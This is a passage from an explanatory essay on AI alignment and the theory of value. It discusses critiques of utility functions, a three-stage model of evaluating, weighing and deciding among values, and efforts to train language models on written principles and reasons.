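The first is that preference is too thin a concept. A preference records that one option ranks above another but not why. People explain their choices with richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, which both describe and evaluate a thing. A system given only a reader's choice of one novel over another cannot predict whether she would like a third. It could make a better prediction if the data also showed that she found the first one funny.

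Their second complaint, which Anderson shares, is that some values cannot be measured on a common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them, and a single utility function cannot represent this.

Their third complaint is that the theory doesn't explain how to reason about preferences. It can be used to work out which means serve an end, but not how to value animals' lives or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest borrowing from formal theories of argument. Suppose someone argues that a woman should emigrate because she will be safe in the new country. A friend objects that the country jails people like her, and a third person replies that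 it repealed that law last year. If nobody can answer the reply, the objection fails and the original argument stands. A program can apply such rules to thousands of arguments. But people must still supply the premises, so the program would not persuade someone who did not already care about safety.

### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling human decisions in three stages. Suppose the woman has a third option, a poorer country that is just as unfree as the first.

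| | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the democracy | Best | Worst |
| Move to the richer autocracy | Joint worst | Best |
| Move to the poorer autocracy | Joint worst | Middle |

In the first stage, she evaluates the options separately by each value, as in the table. In the second, she commensurates the values, weighing them against each other as far as she can. The richer autocracy ranks above the poorer one because it offers more security and no less freedom. But if she cannot say how much security would make up for losing her freedom, she does not rank staying against either autocracy. In the third, she decides. She rules out the poorer autocracy and may choose either of the other options, much as Sen's doctor could choose either of hers.

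In other situations the second stage produces a complete ranking. Most people buying groceries can weigh price against quality, and a utility function describes their choices well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore accept numerical rewards for systems with narrow tasks. They offer the three stages as a description of how people decide, not as a design for AI. For general-purpose assistants, they want developers to replace the goal of satisfying preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Because this proposal judges an AI system's ends by agreement, it leaves open whether reason alone could show that an end is mistaken.

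Defenders of utility functions can answer much of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a utility function can cover whole histories and so give weight to a kept promise. Two utility functions, one for freedom and one for security, would reproduce the emigrant's incomplete ranking exactly. The theory is also precise enough to fail a test, as Ajayi and colleagues' experiment shows, whereas nobody has an equally exact test of whether someone has weighed her values well. But the two utility functions would not record why she values freedom, which an adviser would need to know if the democracy passed a censorship law. The theory's generality is also a weakness, because even an agent that does nothing can be described as maximising some utility function, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out.

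In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for "thick models of value", which would have more structure than a preference ranking or a page of text. Such a model should separate lasting values from passing preferences and help a system apply those values in new situations. It might record that someone who watches television every evening values reading more than television, and why.

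*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a substitute. The review probably overstates how common this is, because it selected papers that cited four influential works, some of which are among the best-known papers on training AI from human preferences. But those works shaped how developers train language models, so the finding still describes an important part of the field.

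### Training on reasons

Developers now also train models on written values and the reasons for them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models sets out how they should act and why. In a method called Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and developers then train it on the revisions.

In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubted that imitation or self-criticism could teach a model to reason reliably about values, partly because even strong models then struggled to match people's judgments on subtle questions. Models have improved a great deal since, but that does not solve another problem the group raised. Without a theory of good reasoning about values, developers can check a model's conclusions only against people's judgments, which are often mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest collecting people's judgments, using a program to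 build consistent sets of arguments from them, and training the model on the results. This might make a model contradict itself less often, but if someone like Victor supplied the judgments, the model could learn to argue consistently for letting the town's children fall ill.
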